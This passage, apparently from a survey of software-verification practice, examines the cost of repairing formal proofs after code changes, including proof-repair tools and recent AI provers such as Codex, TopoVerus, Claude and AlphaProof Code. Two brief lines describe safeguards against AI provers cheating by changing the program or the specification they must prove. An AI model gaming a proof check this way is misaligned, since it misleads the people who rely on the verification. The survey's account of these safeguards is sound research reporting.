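Staying on an old version of a proof tool postpones proof repairs, but the project also misses fixes for soundness bugs, which could let the tool accept a false statement. The team has found 26 such bugs in F\* over the years, most of them involving odd programs that few people would write.

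Some repairs were so large that the team didn't attempt them. Low\*, the part of F\* used for C-like programs, made it hard to reason about pointers, and one library for doubly linked lists took a team member more than six months. The team developed a better alternative called Steel, but by then there was too much Low\* code to move over, and HACL\* still uses Low\*.

In another case, the team discovered years into the project that adding zero to a null pointer was undefined behaviour in C, so their model of the language was slightly wrong. They worked out a correction, but it would have affected so many proofs that they ran extra tests on the generated C code instead. Shortly before they published their retrospective, the C standards committee approved a change that made the operation legal. Few verification projects can expect the things they model to change to match their specifications.

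The Mariposa study found that 2.6% of solver queries were unstable, but proofs in Project Everest's builds fail without explanation far less often. The Project Everest Team points out that with 600,000 proof obligations, even a failure rate of 0.001% would cause about six unexplained failures in each build, and they don't see that many. One reason for the difference is that Mariposa deliberately shuffled and renamed each query, while an ordinary build mostly repeats queries that worked last time. The team's main proofs have also been through tens of thousands of changes, so the team has already repaired most of the fragile ones. Newer proofs fail more often, and one developer's edit can break someone else's proof.

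EverParse, one part of Everest, has needed very little re-proof. It generates C code that checks whether incoming data has the right format. For part of Windows networking, engineers wrote about 5,000 lines describing message formats, from which EverParse generated about 30,000 lines of verified C. When a format changes, they edit the description and run EverParse again. The code has been in production for five years without incident, and nobody has had to patch it by hand.

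### Proofs that run on every code change

*Continuous Formal Verification of Amazon s2n* (Chudnov, Collins and colleagues, 2018) describes a narrower approach, applied to Amazon's implementation of TLS, the protocol that secures most web traffic. Amazon verified selected parts of the library rather than all of it, and the proofs rerun automatically after each change to the code. Most changes then need little or no proof work from the developers.

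The proofs use SAW, a tool from the company Galois that analyses C and x86 code. *Verification is Engineering* (Dodds, 2020), a talk about the company's proof work, reports that Galois went from about 400 verified lines and one full-time engineer to about 20,000 lines and six engineers in two years. Verified lines per engineer rose from about 400 to about 3,300, although the figures don't separate new proofs from upkeep. Dodds says the most useful code is updated constantly, so the ideal proof would update itself, but concedes that this might not be realistic.

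### What people who do this work report

Two interview studies from 2025 cover many more projects, though in less detail. For the first, *Toward Practical Deductive Verification*, Brugger, Denis and Müller interviewed 30 people from 17 institutions who prove programs correct, either in proof assistants or with tools like Dafny. They analysed 29 of the interviews. Only nine participants worked in industry, but 27 interviews covered at least one industrial project.

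Twelve of the 29 brought up proof maintenance, and eight complained about proof instability. One said that after a slight change to a definition, "random proofs" broke in the project's automatic checks. Staffing was a more common concern. Nineteen thought verification requires a lot of expertise, and nine described it as a different way of thinking from ordinary programming. An organisation that loses its only proof expert may therefore find it hard to hire another.

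Brugger and colleagues conclude that a consensus favors verifying "frozen" code that no longer changes. This seems too strong, since they count only four interviewees who gave maintainability as a reason for choosing what to verify. They also note that verifying frozen code conflicts with other advice from the interviews, which is to start verification early in a project, when the code changes most.

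For the second study, *On the Impact of Formal Verification on Software Development* (2025), Mugnier, Zhou and colleagues talked to 14 experienced Dafny users between September 2024 and March 2025. Each had worked on a project with more than 500 lines of code, and several projects had more than 10,000.

The participants' experience of brittle proofs varied a lot. Three had never encountered one, probably because their proofs were simple. Another three had suffered serious delays, and one described a major refactoring that took a month. A participant with a verified file system wasn't confident that the proofs would still work if the project were twice as big. Several participants now limit how much work the solver may do on each proof, so that a brittle proof fails early, but nobody has a reliable way to choose the limit. Two have raised it as their projects grew.

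The same participants reported that verification made some changes easier. If a programmer rewrites a function to make it faster and its specification stays the same, Dafny can check that the new version still does what the rest of the program needs. This let people try optimisations they would otherwise have considered too risky. When a change did break something, the failed proof helped them see which parts of the program the change affected.

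These findings are consistent with the complaints about brittleness because the two concern different kinds of change. A local edit that leaves the specification unchanged is the best case for a tool like Dafny, as local optimisations were for seL4. The month-long refactoring dealt with proofs that had become too hard for the solver to handle reliably.

Verification also changes code review. Three participants found their reviews large because one change could involve the specification, the proof and the code that Dafny generates in another language. Most reviewers skip the proofs, which the machine checks, and concentrate on the specifications. One participant reported that somebody had changed an unverified library but not the contract describing it. The proofs still passed, although they now relied on a false description.

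### A wrong specification in libcrux

A public dispute in February 2026 over libcrux, a cryptographic library from the company CE Labs, was about specifications that reviewers had missed. On 5 February, Symbolic Software, a company that sells cryptographic audits, published five vulnerabilities in libcrux and related libraries. CE Labs published a reply a week later. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* quotes from that reply.

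CE Labs attributed one problem to a fallback for a processor-specific instruction and another to an unverified wrapper around code from HACL\*. It said that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code, and that it would be very interested in any bug that verification should have caught. It had also accused Symbolic Software of acting in bad faith. Symbolic Software objected that the reply ignored four vulnerabilities, including the most serious ones, and it then looked for errors in the verified part.

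It reported three, all in the code for ML-KEM, a standard method for agreeing on a secret key that should resist attacks by quantum computers. Two were in the specification. The simpler one is a rounding mistake in a function that expands a compressed number `x` of `d` bits:

`decompress(x) = (3329 · x + c) / 2^d`, rounded down

Correct rounding requires `c` to be half of 2^d. For one-bit numbers, `c` is therefore 1, so 0 expands to 0 and 1 expands to 1665. The specification instead used 1664, the right value for the compression function just above it, so it expanded 0 to 832 and 1 to 2496.

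The program itself was correct, so to CE Labs' credit, someone using this part of libcrux would have got the right answers. A real attempt to prove that the program met this specification would therefore have failed and exposed the mistake in the specification. But the build settings made F\* accept that proof without checking it. The mistake had been there since August 2024, and the project's documentation listed the proof as complete.

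The third error was a lemma claiming that certain 12-bit values fit into a single bit. F\* would have rejected it, but the file was on a list of slow modules that the default build didn't check, and Symbolic Software found no automatic run that checked it. Skipping slow proofs is an understandable way to save time when code changes often, but if no other run checks them, nobody knows whether they ever worked or still do.

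The errors in libcrux survived because F\* never checked the relevant proofs, so a full run would have caught the rounding mistake. But if a programmer had made the same mistake in the code, the program and the specification would both have expanded 0 to 832, and the proof would have succeeded. It would have succeeded again after every later optimisation, port and prover upgrade, because re-proof checks the program against the specification, not the specification against the published standard. Those later successes would have added no evidence that the specification was right. A simple test that expands 0 would have found the mistake.

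This account comes almost entirely from one side of a bitter argument, but the claims about the formula and the build settings are specific enough for anyone with the source code to check.

### What is missing from the record

Few projects publish how much effort each change took. CompCert has almost 18 years of releases but no effort figures for them, and the best number comes from researchers who needed it to show that their method took little effort. Everest's "nearly a year" is calendar time for an unknown number of people. The month of refactoring in the Dafny study is one person's recollection. Even planning relies heavily on intuition and expertise, according to *Code to Qed, the Project Manager's Guide to Proof Engineering* (2024).

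Version histories could fill some of this gap, because they record which proof lines changed and when. They don't record how long an engineer spent on a two-line fix, or a repair that someone worked on for a month and then deleted. To get better data, a project would have to log the hours spent on each change, as the seL4 team did for its confidentiality proof.

Abandoned proofs are even harder to find, because most teams that run out of money or patience don't publish a retrospective. The Everest team is a rare exception. In a 50-page retrospective, it describes failing to finish its proof of the TLS handshake, the exchange that sets up a secure connection. The team had a detailed proof on paper but never carried it over to the code, partly because people's priorities changed. Other researchers later built on the same methods to prove the security of a different implementation.

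The interview studies are also unlikely to include people who tried verification, spent months repairing proofs and went back to testing. Mugnier and colleagues recruited people through Dafny's maintainers, personal contacts and referrals, and 17 of the 30 people in the study by Brugger and colleagues help develop verification tools that they use. Published reports therefore probably understate the effort a typical organisation would face, especially one without its own proof experts.

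There is also a bias in the other direction, because many of these projects were research and their teams were inventing tools and methods as they went. Everest might have needed much less upkeep if it had started with a stable language. Nobody has the data to work out which bias is larger.

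## Which designs and tools make repair cheaper?

The best-measured way to reduce proof work is to prove a small checker correct instead of the program whose output it checks. Rideau and Leroy (2010), in *Validating Register Allocation and Spilling*, needed 900 lines of proof for a program that checks one difficult step of CompCert. A full proof of that step takes more than 10,000 lines. Developers can also replace the unproved program without writing a new proof. Three other designs also reduce repair work, but there is less evidence of how much.

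| Design | Example | What happens after a change | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable interfaces | CompCert's passes | Engineers redo only the proofs behind the interface | Early work on the interface, which is hard to change later |
| Automation that searches again | Amazon's s2n | A tool looks for a new proof | It often fails once somebody restructures the code |
| Generating code and proof together | Cogent, Fiat Cryptography | An engineer reruns the generator | Programmers can only write what the generator supports |
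| Verified checker | CompCert's register allocation | The checker tests the new output | It can reject correct output, and checking takes time |

### Fixing the interfaces first

CompCert's passes already have stable interfaces between them, and a port of CompCert from Rocq to Lean gives an idea of what it takes to set up such interfaces. *CompCert4Lean* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the port, in which AI agents worked on 166 units in parallel. The agents translated the definitions and theorem statements first, then reviewed them before starting most of the proofs.

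Reviewing and repairing those definitions and statements used about 59% of the tokens recorded for the whole port (tokens are the units of text that a language model reads and writes). The team ran 11 broad rounds of review, although they found the last problem with wide consequences in the third. The effort seems to have been worthwhile, because in the final stage of proof work only two of the accepted definitions and statements turned out to be wrong, and both needed only local repairs.

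An interface for proofs also has to include the reasoning principles that later proofs use, as well as true statements. In one case, a translated definition was logically equivalent to the original and everything compiled, but it lacked the induction principle that later proofs needed.

Engineers can also design a proof so that it holds for any choice the program might make. One of the agents later added a pass to the Lean compiler that copies pieces of code and redirects execution between the copies. The proof of this pass holds whichever copies execution goes through, so the agent could use it for two different optimizations. Changing the rule for when to copy a loop doesn't affect the proof. The generalized seL4 proofs, which hold for a range of board constants, use the same idea. The more general theorem takes more work to prove at the start, and it doesn't guarantee that the choices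 are good.

### Automation that searches again

According to Galois' *Proofs Should Repair Themselves*, tools like those behind Amazon's s2n checks can recheck an edit within seconds and often find a new proof if the change is small. If somebody restructures the code too much, the tools typically fail even when the code is correct. An expert then has to rebuild the internal parts of the proof by hand, and such experts are scarce.

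For example, if a programmer changes the midpoint in a binary search from `low + (high - low) / 2` to `high - (high - low) / 2`, the result still lies between `low` and `high`, and a solver can prove this without help. But if the programmer rewrites the loop to store the start and length of the search range, someone has to write a new invariant before the solver can complete the proof, because the old one uses `high`, which no longer exists.

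Galois recommends separating the facts that any correct version must satisfy from those that only reflect how the code is written. For example, a rewrite that replaces the variables `low` and `high` would invalidate "the value lies between `low` and `high`" but not "the value, if present, is inside the search range". This separation makes repairs smaller, but someone still has to define the search range for the new version.

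### Generating code and proof together

A generator can produce a program and its proof from one description, as EverParse does for message formats.

Klein and colleagues apply this approach to file systems with Cogent, a functional programming language. Its compiler produces C code along with an Isabelle proof that the C code matches the Cogent program. In their view, the main benefit is that engineers can reason about the Cogent program instead of the C code, which is more productive.

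Cogent's original design has no loops or recursion, so programmers have to write them in C and verify them separately. The generated proof also covers only the translation. If engineers change what the file system does when the disk is full, they still have to repair the proof that the Cogent program meets its specification.

Fiat Cryptography generates arithmetic code for cryptographic algorithms, which often need the remainder after division by a large prime `p`. Many of these primes have the form 2^k − c, where `c` is small. This allows a shortcut. If x = 2^k · h + l, then:

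`x mod p = (c · h + l) mod p`

The shortcut works because 2^k and `c` have the same remainder when divided by the prime 2^k − c. For example, 100 = 32 · 3 + 4. With k = 5 and c = 1, the prime is 31 and the shortcut gives 3 + 4 = 7, the remainder of 100 divided by 31. With c = 3, the prime is 29 and the shortcut gives 9 + 4 = 13, the remainder of 100 divided by 29. One proof covers every value of `k` and `c`, so engineers can switch to another prime of this form without proving the shortcut again. To use a method that the generator doesn't support, they have to extend the generator and prove the extension correct.

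In *Scaling the Evolution of Verified Software*, Gopinathan (2024) generates C programs and their proofs directly from specifications. One example is a function that frees a linked list's memory. In some cases, this removed the maintenance work entirely.

### A verified checker, step by step

A program can use any number of variables, but a processor has a limited number of registers. A compiler's register allocator decides where to keep each variable at each point in the program, and it *spills* values to memory when the registers run out. CompCert's proved spilling method was very simple. It was adequate for PowerPC processors, which have plenty of registers, but not for x86. Rideau and Leroy considered proving a more sophisticated method "a daunting task".

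They let an unproved program do the allocation instead, and put a proved checker after it:

```
new_code = allocate(old_code)
if check(old_code, new_code) then use new_code
else stop compiling
```

Here is a small function with two proposed allocations. The arguments `a` and `b` arrive in registers `R1` and `R2`, and the function must return its result in `R1`.

```
original          proposal A          proposal B
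t = a + b         R2 = R1 + R2        R1 = R1 + R2
u = t * a         R1 = R2 * R1        R1 = R1 * R1
return u          return R1           return R1
```

The checker first confirms that each proposal has the same operations as the original. It then works backwards through the code and keeps a list of which variable must equal which register. For proposal A, it does the following:

1. Before the return, `u` must equal `R1`.
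2. Before the multiplication, `t` must equal `R2` and `a` must equal `R1`.
3. Before the addition, `a` must equal `R1` and `b` must equal `R2`.
4. The arguments arrive in exactly those registers, so the checker accepts the proposal.

For proposal B, both `t` and `a` must equal `R1` before the multiplication. But the addition has just stored `t` in `R1`, overwriting `a`, so the checker rejects the proposal. The rejection is correct because if `a` is 2 and `b` is 3, the original returns 10 and proposal B returns 25.

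The checker tracks values that the allocator spills from a register to memory. If a variable must equal the memory slot after the move, it must equal the register before the move. When the code contains a loop, the checker analyzes the loop repeatedly until the list of required equalities stops changing.

Rideau and Leroy proved in Coq that whenever the checker accepts, the two versions of the code behave identically. The proof doesn't depend on how the allocator works, so the theorem still applies if a developer rewrites or replaces the allocator.

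*Register allocation*, a blog post by an intern at the research group Gallium, describes an early test of this approach. The intern replaced CompCert's allocator with one that uses integer linear programming, a general method for finding the best solution under a set of constraints. The new allocator needed no correctness proof, but the checker needed updating because CompCert had gained new instructions and a different memory model since 2010, and the intern had changed one of the compiler's internal languages.

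With the new allocator, compiling a set of benchmarks took about five minutes, compared with two seconds for the existing compiler, and the resulting programs were not consistently faster. Because nobody had spent months proving the allocator correct, this poor result wasted much less work than it otherwise would have.

This design is now part of CompCert. For the Lean port, Wang and colleagues wrote a new allocator of about 1,600 lines and, instead of proving it correct, used the same kind of checker. *DeCompCert* (2026) applies CompCert's checker to decompilation. An unproved decompiler takes code that uses registers and produces a candidate for the earlier version, which used variables. The checker then tests whether the register code is a valid allocation of that candidate. If it is, CompCert's existing theorem applies.

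### What a checker can't guarantee

If the checker rejects the allocator's output, the compiler stops and the user gets no program. The theorem doesn't limit how often this happens, so it would still hold if the allocator always returned nonsense and the compiler never produced a program.

The checker can also reject correct output, since Rideau and Leroy proved only that whatever it accepts is correct. It raised no false alarms on CompCert's test suite, and it found several real mistakes in one of their spilling methods. But it couldn't handle rematerialization, in which an allocator recalculates a constant instead of keeping it in memory. Supporting that would mean extending the checker and its proof.

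A later compiler experiment by Wang and colleagues shows that a rejection can come late. An agent changed how the Lean compiler arranges blocks of code, and a code-layout checker then stopped the compiler from compiling SQLite, a database program with over 230,000 lines of code. The next version fixed the problem.

*Verified Spilling and Translation Validation with Repair* describes an algorithm that takes spilling decisions from an untrusted source and corrects them where necessary, which avoids some rejections.

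CompCert's theorem also doesn't guarantee that the compiler's optimizations are effective, only that compilation preserves a program's meaning (Fasse, 2021). A new allocator could pass every check and make programs much slower, so developers still need benchmarks.

A checker can also rely on a wrong specification. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022) describes instructions that overwrote registers CompCert's specification didn't list as overwritten. As a result, a developer could change the code generator, complete the correctness proof and still get a compiler that produced incorrect code. A checker that used the same list would let an allocator keep a value in one of those registers while the instruction overwrote it.

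### How much effort a checker saves

Rinard (2026) makes a direct comparison in *Quantitative Comparison of Credible Compilation and Verification In Coding Agent Compiler Development*. Rinard supervised an AI coding agent as it wrote three optimizations for Axon, a compiler for a simple language inspired by Fortran. The optimizations remove code that can never run, remove assignments that nothing uses, and replace variables with known constants.

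The agent wrote each optimization twice. One version came with a full correctness proof. The other had no proof, but each time it ran, it produced a certificate explaining how the old and new code correspond, which a verified checker then tested. Adding up Rinard's figures gives these totals:

| Work | Agent's active time | Lines of proof added |
|---|---|---|
| Three optimizations with certificates | 2 h 33 min | 0 |
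| Updates to the checker | 3 h 55 min | 791 |
| Three fully proved optimizations | 23 h 49 min | 18,637 |

The full proofs took about nine times as long, or 3.7 times if you include the checker updates. Rinard treats the updates as infrastructure that all optimizations share. This makes sense for a mature compiler, but in this experiment the updates took longer than the optimizations. Some updates were needed because the checker rejected correct code, such as a program with an instruction that jumps to itself.

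The effect on compile time depended on the size of the program. For one of the largest test programs, checking the replacement of constants took 14 times as long as making the replacements and writing the certificate. The fully proved version still took almost ten times as long as all three steps together, because the agent had chosen slow algorithms that were easier to reason about. For a small program that multiplies two vectors, the fully proved version took only about a third as long as the three steps.

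Rinard suggests using a checker while an optimization is still changing and writing a full proof once its design is stable. The experiment covered only three simple optimizations with one agent and one supervisor, so the exact ratios may not apply elsewhere. Rinard expects the gap to be larger for complicated steps like register allocation. Rideau and Leroy's finding of a tenfold difference in proof length is consistent with this.

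### Finding the proofs to rerun

Even with a good design, some proofs will break, and a project has to find them. Rerunning every proof can take hours, as it does for seL4. *Regression proof selection* avoids this by rerunning only the proofs that depend on something that changed. Programmers select tests in a similar way, often by which lines of the program each test executes, but *QED at Large* notes that this measure has no clear equivalent for lemmas with complex conditions.

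The tool iCoq, by Çelik, Palmskog and Gligoric, records which definitions, statements and proofs depend on each other. If only the proof of a lemma changes, iCoq reruns that proof but not the ones that cite the lemma. If the lemma's statement changes, iCoq also reruns the proofs that cite it.

In its developers' 2017 evaluation on several large Coq projects, iCoq was up to ten times faster than checking everything from scratch. But it must still recheck almost all of the proofs after a change to a definition that the whole project uses, and it doesn't repair any of them.

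### Copying an earlier repair

PUMPKIN PATCH, which Ringer, Yazdani and colleagues introduced in 2018, works from a repair that a person has already made. Suppose an engineer strengthens a lemma about binary search from "the midpoint is at most `high`" to "the midpoint is less than `high` whenever the range contains more than one position". Proofs that relied on the original version break.

An engineer repairs one broken proof by adding the fact that "less than" implies "at most". PUMPKIN PATCH compares the old and new proofs and turns that step into a patch that the engineer can use in the other broken proofs.

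The tool was a proof of concept. Its developers used it on real Coq projects to change specifications, move definitions from one type to another, and update the standard library. It only works on proofs that break in a similar way, and it needs an example repair to learn from, so it can't help with the first repair of a new kind, which is often the hardest.

### Carrying proofs to a new data type

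PUMPKIN Pi, the tool in *Proof Repair across Type Equivalences*, repairs proofs after a data type changes. It works when the old and new types are *equivalent*, meaning that functions can convert values between them and converting a value there and back always returns the original.

For example, suppose a program represents a switch as either `On` or `Off`, and a developer replaces this with a wrapper around a Boolean value:

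```
old type:   On          Off
new type:   Wrap true   Wrap false
```

The program has a function `flip` and a lemma that flipping a switch twice changes nothing. The old proof has separate cases for `On` and `Off`. The engineer specifies that `On` corresponds to `Wrap true` and `Off` to `Wrap false`. PUMPKIN Pi then replaces the old values in the function and the proof, and turns the two cases into cases for `true` and `false`. The result doesn't use the old type, so the engineer can delete it. The opposite mapping would also be an equivalence, so the engineer has to choose the intended one.

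Other changes need more input from the engineer. Unary numbers represent 3 as "one more than one more than one more than zero", while binary numbers represent it as 11. Because the two types have different building blocks, an engineer moving proofs from unary to binary has to supply binary versions of "zero" and "one more than", and a matching form of induction.

The new type can also contain extra information. If a developer replaces ordinary lists with lists that record their length, someone has to prove that the recorded lengths are right. PUMPKIN Pi separates this proof from the rest of the repair, which it automates.

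The tool's developers demonstrated it in eight case studies, one of which helped an industrial proof engineer. The case studies show that the tool can handle quite different changes, but they do not show how often it would help in a project's daily maintenance.

The original version of PUMPKIN Pi needs an exact two-way conversion, which some types don't have. For example, the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) both represent one half, so converting (2, 4) to a number and back might give (1, 2) instead. *Proof Repair across Quotient Type Equivalences* (2023) extends PUMPKIN Pi to types like this, where several values count as equal.

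Neither version can supply an argument that the old proof didn't contain. If a developer adds optional patterns to the regular expression matcher, the tool may carry over the old cases, but someone still has to prove the new one.

### Finding a new invariant by running the program

Gopinathan's tool Sisyphus handles the replacement of an algorithm with a new one that does the same job, a change PUMPKIN Pi isn't designed for. Given an OCaml function, its Coq proof, and a new version of the function, Sisyphus compares the two versions to find which parts correspond, builds an outline of the new proof, and generates possible invariants to fill the gaps.

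Sisyphus first tests candidate invariants on actual runs of the program, because there can be far too many to try proving each one. Coq proofs can run as programs, so the tool runs the unfinished proof on specific inputs to work out what the invariant has to satisfy.

Here is a simplified example. A function copies the sequence 4, 7, 9 into an array. The old version fills the array from the left, and the new one fills it from the right. After one step, the new version has this array:

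```
[ empty, empty, 9 ]
```

Under the old invariant, the first `i` entries match the sequence after `i` steps. This is false here, because the first entry should be 4. Another candidate, that the last `i` entries match, is true. Sisyphus discards the old invariant and tries to complete the proof with the new one. A few test runs can't show that an invariant always holds, but Coq checks the final proof, so a bad guess can only waste time.

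In 2023, Gopinathan, Keoliya and Sergey tested Sisyphus on ten OCaml functions from popular libraries. It found suitable invariants for all ten and left a few easy facts for a person to prove. The result is impressive, but ten library functions are far less code than a kernel like seL4.

Sisyphus also requires the specification to stay the same. It therefore couldn't have handled the change to the garbage collector CertiGC, which altered the specifications of the C functions as well as the code. PUMPKIN Pi wouldn't have helped much either, because the main difficulty was a false invariant, not a new representation of the same data. PUMPKIN PATCH would have needed somebody to repair a similar proof first.

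## How far have AI provers lowered the cost of repair?

AI provers have made first proofs much cheaper, and they can now help with repairs that the older tools couldn't attempt, including the one to CertiGC. There is much less evidence on how far they lower the cost of repair, because the largest projects' main results are for first proofs.

### Repairing CertiGC with Codex

Before CertiGC's developers brought in Codex, they had written the data structures for the remembered sets and verified the C function that processes the sets' entries. They also had proofs of the lower-level functions that copy objects. This left Codex with the proofs of the collection step, the collection loop and the theorem about live data, along with the definitions connecting them.

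Wang describes a simple loop in which Codex looked at a failing proof, searched for related lemmas, edited a small region and recompiled the affected file. A server connected to Rocq let it start at the point of failure, see what remained to be proved and try short sequences of tactics before editing anything.

Besides patching proof scripts, Codex proposed the new invariant, wrote its formal definition and introduced the lemma that the invariant still holds after the collector empties a remembered set. People limited changes to the specification, reviewed the theorem statements and told Codex how to restructure some of the lemmas. Codex repaired the proofs about the C code before the final theorem, so that the theorem would stay connected to the program.

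This is the same kind of change as reply capabilities in seL4, which falsified old invariants and took about a person-year. Wang made no controlled timing comparison, so we don't know how much less work the CertiGC repair took. A garbage collector is also much smaller than a kernel.

Wang calls the work supervised maintenance and doesn't claim that Codex discovered the proof by itself. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes a similar division of labour with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, which could complete many complex proof steps alone but still needed a human "project manager" to guide it through the whole formalization.

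### Repairing failed Verus proofs

*Curriculum Proof Repair with Learned Counterexamples* (Sun, Yang and Pei, 2026) presents TopoVerus, a language model trained to repair Verus proofs. Verus often reports only that some condition failed, so TopoVerus first writes a counterexample, a specific program state that shows what is wrong, and then a repaired proof.

Their main example is a binary search that finds where a value belongs in a sorted list. It uses the old midpoint formula, `(low + high) / 2`, but the specification limits the list to 10,000 elements, so the sum can't overflow. The correct proof has five loop invariants. One limits the length of the list, two keep `low` and `high` in range, and two describe the part of the list already searched:

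- Every element before position `low` is smaller than the target.
- Every element after position `high` is larger than the target.

Suppose the last invariant wrongly includes position `high`. With the list [1, 3, 5] and target 5, one pass of the loop leaves both `low` and `high` at position 2. The faulty invariant requires the element at position 2 to be larger than 5, but it equals 5. This state shows that the invariant should exclude `high`, so the repair is to replace `high <= i` with `high < i`.

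A counterexample is less helpful if the invariants about the range are missing, because the solver may then fail for other reasons first. Sun and colleagues therefore reward the model for writing invariants in a sensible order:

`order reward = (A / B) × (C / D)`

Here `B` is the number of invariants in a reference proof, and `A` is how many of them the model wrote. `D` is the number of dependencies between the invariants it wrote, and `C` is how many of those list the prerequisite first. If the model writes four of five invariants and gets three of four dependencies in order, the reward is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. The model also gets a reward when Verus accepts the proof. It gets no reward if it changes the program or the specification, which would be an easy way to cheat.

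On 471 problems from seven benchmarks, TopoVerus succeeded on 61.6% at the first attempt and 72.2% within three attempts. The best competitor, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 2025, reached 55.9% and 65.9%. Reasoning with counterexamples raised the first-attempt rate by 11.2 percentage points compared with explanations in ordinary language. *ExVerus* also gives a model counterexamples, but it generates and refines them while it runs, so each repair takes more computation. TopoVerus learns to produce a useful counterexample in a single pass.

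TopoVerus repairs failed proof attempts while the program and specification stay the same, which is a narrower sense of "repair" than in the rest of this history. Nobody tested whether it could restore an old proof after a working program changed. The same loop should still be useful after a small code change, because the developer would also start with a failed proof and an error from Verus.

Most of the problems are also small. More than half come from a set of programs with disguised variable names, and only 53 come from real systems software. If an edit broke 100 proofs and the 72% success rate applied to them, about 28 would still need a stronger model or a person.

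### No crashes in 123 libraries

Anthropic and the verification company Theorem have produced the largest body of AI-written software proofs so far. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

The specifications came from fuzz tests, which run a library on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to find crashes. Each test has an entry point, a function that passes the input to the part of the library under test. The libraries are enrolled in OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for fuzzing open-source software, so their developers had already written these functions.

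Such a test is close to a specification. It checks that the program doesn't crash on the inputs tried, and the theorem extends this to every input below a size limit. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude proved this for 239 entry points and all inputs under 64 MB. The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could not cover them all.

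The theorem states that the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion. It applies to a formal model of a RISC-V processor and a Linux environment. It doesn't require correct output, so a decompression library that returned an empty file every time could satisfy it.

OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts the total length of the proofs at about 180 million lines of Rocq, or 900 times the size of the 2009 seL4 proof. The average is 750,000 lines per entry point. For a binary with 18,000 RISC-V instructions, the proof is about 600,000 lines long, or 33 lines per instruction.

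At the seL4 team's rate of 15,000 lines per person-year, 180 million lines would take 12,000 person-years. This greatly overstates Claude's useful work, since machine-written proofs can be very repetitive and the absence of crashes is a far weaker property than full correctness. But no team of people could have written proofs of this size for 123 libraries. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) gives a larger figure, a billion lines of Rocq. The figures may differ because only one includes discarded attempts.

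Claude also found hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. Claude probably had to redo proofs it had already started because of some of these fixes, as the seL4 engineers did when they fixed bugs.

Some of the work went beyond ruling out crashes. According to OpenNET, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, follows the published standard for its data format. Such a proof requires a specification of what the output should be.

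### Signal's encryption in machine code

Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, applied Google DeepMind's prover of the same name to a harder specification. They proved security properties of libsignal, the reference implementation of the encryption protocol used by the Signal messaging app.

In this system, one AI agent writes specifications under human guidance, and a formal model defines what each instruction of a 64-bit Arm processor does. A team of agents then writes the proofs without human help. A proof counts only if Lean's checker accepts it for the approved specification, so the prover agents can't make their job easier by changing what they have to prove.

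The proofs cover the handshake in which two people agree on a secret key, and Signal's method of repeatedly changing keys during a conversation. They show, among other things, that someone who steals the current keys can't read earlier messages, and that a conversation can become secure again after such a theft.

The agents generated about 6.5 million lines of Lean, which depend on about 26,000 lines of trusted specifications and processor definitions. That is about 250 lines of proof for each line people have to trust. DeepMind's announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), gives "over three million lines" of proof, possibly because it counts fewer kinds of line.

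According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026), the proof covers one program built to exercise one-to-one sessions and messages, not all of libsignal. But the library code inside that program is unmodified, so the result is much more relevant to real users than a proof about a simplified copy.

### Why recompiling can break these proofs

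Both projects prove theorems about compiled programs, so a proof can break even when nobody edits the source code. Here are two simplified builds of the midpoint function. In both, `low` arrives in register `R1` and `high` in `R2`:

```
build 1                     build 2
1000: R3 = R2 - R1          1040: R2 = R2 - R1
1004: R3 = R3 / 2           1044: R2 = R2 / 2
1008: R1 = R1 + R3          1048: R1 = R1 + R2
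1012: return R1             1052: return R1
```

Both builds return the same result. A proof about the first build might include the fact that `R3` holds half the difference after the instruction at address 1004. In the second build, address 1004 contains different code, and half the difference is in `R2`. The proof could also rely on `R2` still holding `high` at the end, which is false in the second build.

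A new compiler version or optimization setting can change the compiled bytes, and so can an edit to another function that shifts everything after it. If the build is reproducible and nothing has changed, the compiler produces the same bytes, so the old proof still applies.

There are good reasons to accept this drawback. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, explains that a proof about the binary doesn't rely on the compiler being correct. The approach also works for programs written in any language, including handwritten machine code. Leip's team proved how a Linux process behaves when it runs a 64-bit x86 program that includes its own copy of the standard C library, so an update to that library would also change the binary.

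A proof about a RISC-V build of libexpat doesn't directly cover the x86 build on somebody's laptop, even if both come from the same source. Leip points out that x86 is much more widely used than RISC-V but harder to model.

In seL4, only the last step of the proof, from C to machine code, depends on the compiler's output, so engineers can rerun that step when the compiler changes and leave the rest alone. The new binary-level proofs could get some of the same benefit by giving each function a fixed contract. A proof about a caller of the midpoint function needs only the fact that the result lies between `low` and `high`, so it needn't mention `R3`.

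Neither the abstract of *AlphaProof Code* nor the opening summary of Anthropic's report gives a figure for re-proving code after an update. Both teams could get one fairly easily by running their provers on the next release of the same library. Until then, the projects' sizes and success counts are evidence only about first proofs.

### Repairing the old proof or writing a new one

If AI can write a proof of this size, a team could throw away the old proof after every change and have a model write a new one. Nobody would need to understand the old script or find out why it broke, so the team would pay for computing instead of manual repair.

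Redoing the proofs for each release is practical only if it takes little work. Rinard's coding agent, which wrote three fully proved compiler optimizations, produced about 780 lines of proof per hour of active time. At that pace, the 750,000 lines for an average entry point in the Anthropic project would take nearly 1,000 agent-hours. This is only a rough estimate, because many agents can work in parallel and a better prover might be much faster. But a library with weekly releases would need that work every week.

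It usually makes more sense to try a repair first. Suppose a new proof costs `R`, a repair attempt costs `r`, and the attempt succeeds with probability `s`. If the team writes a new proof whenever the repair fails, the expected cost is:

`r + (1 - s) × R`

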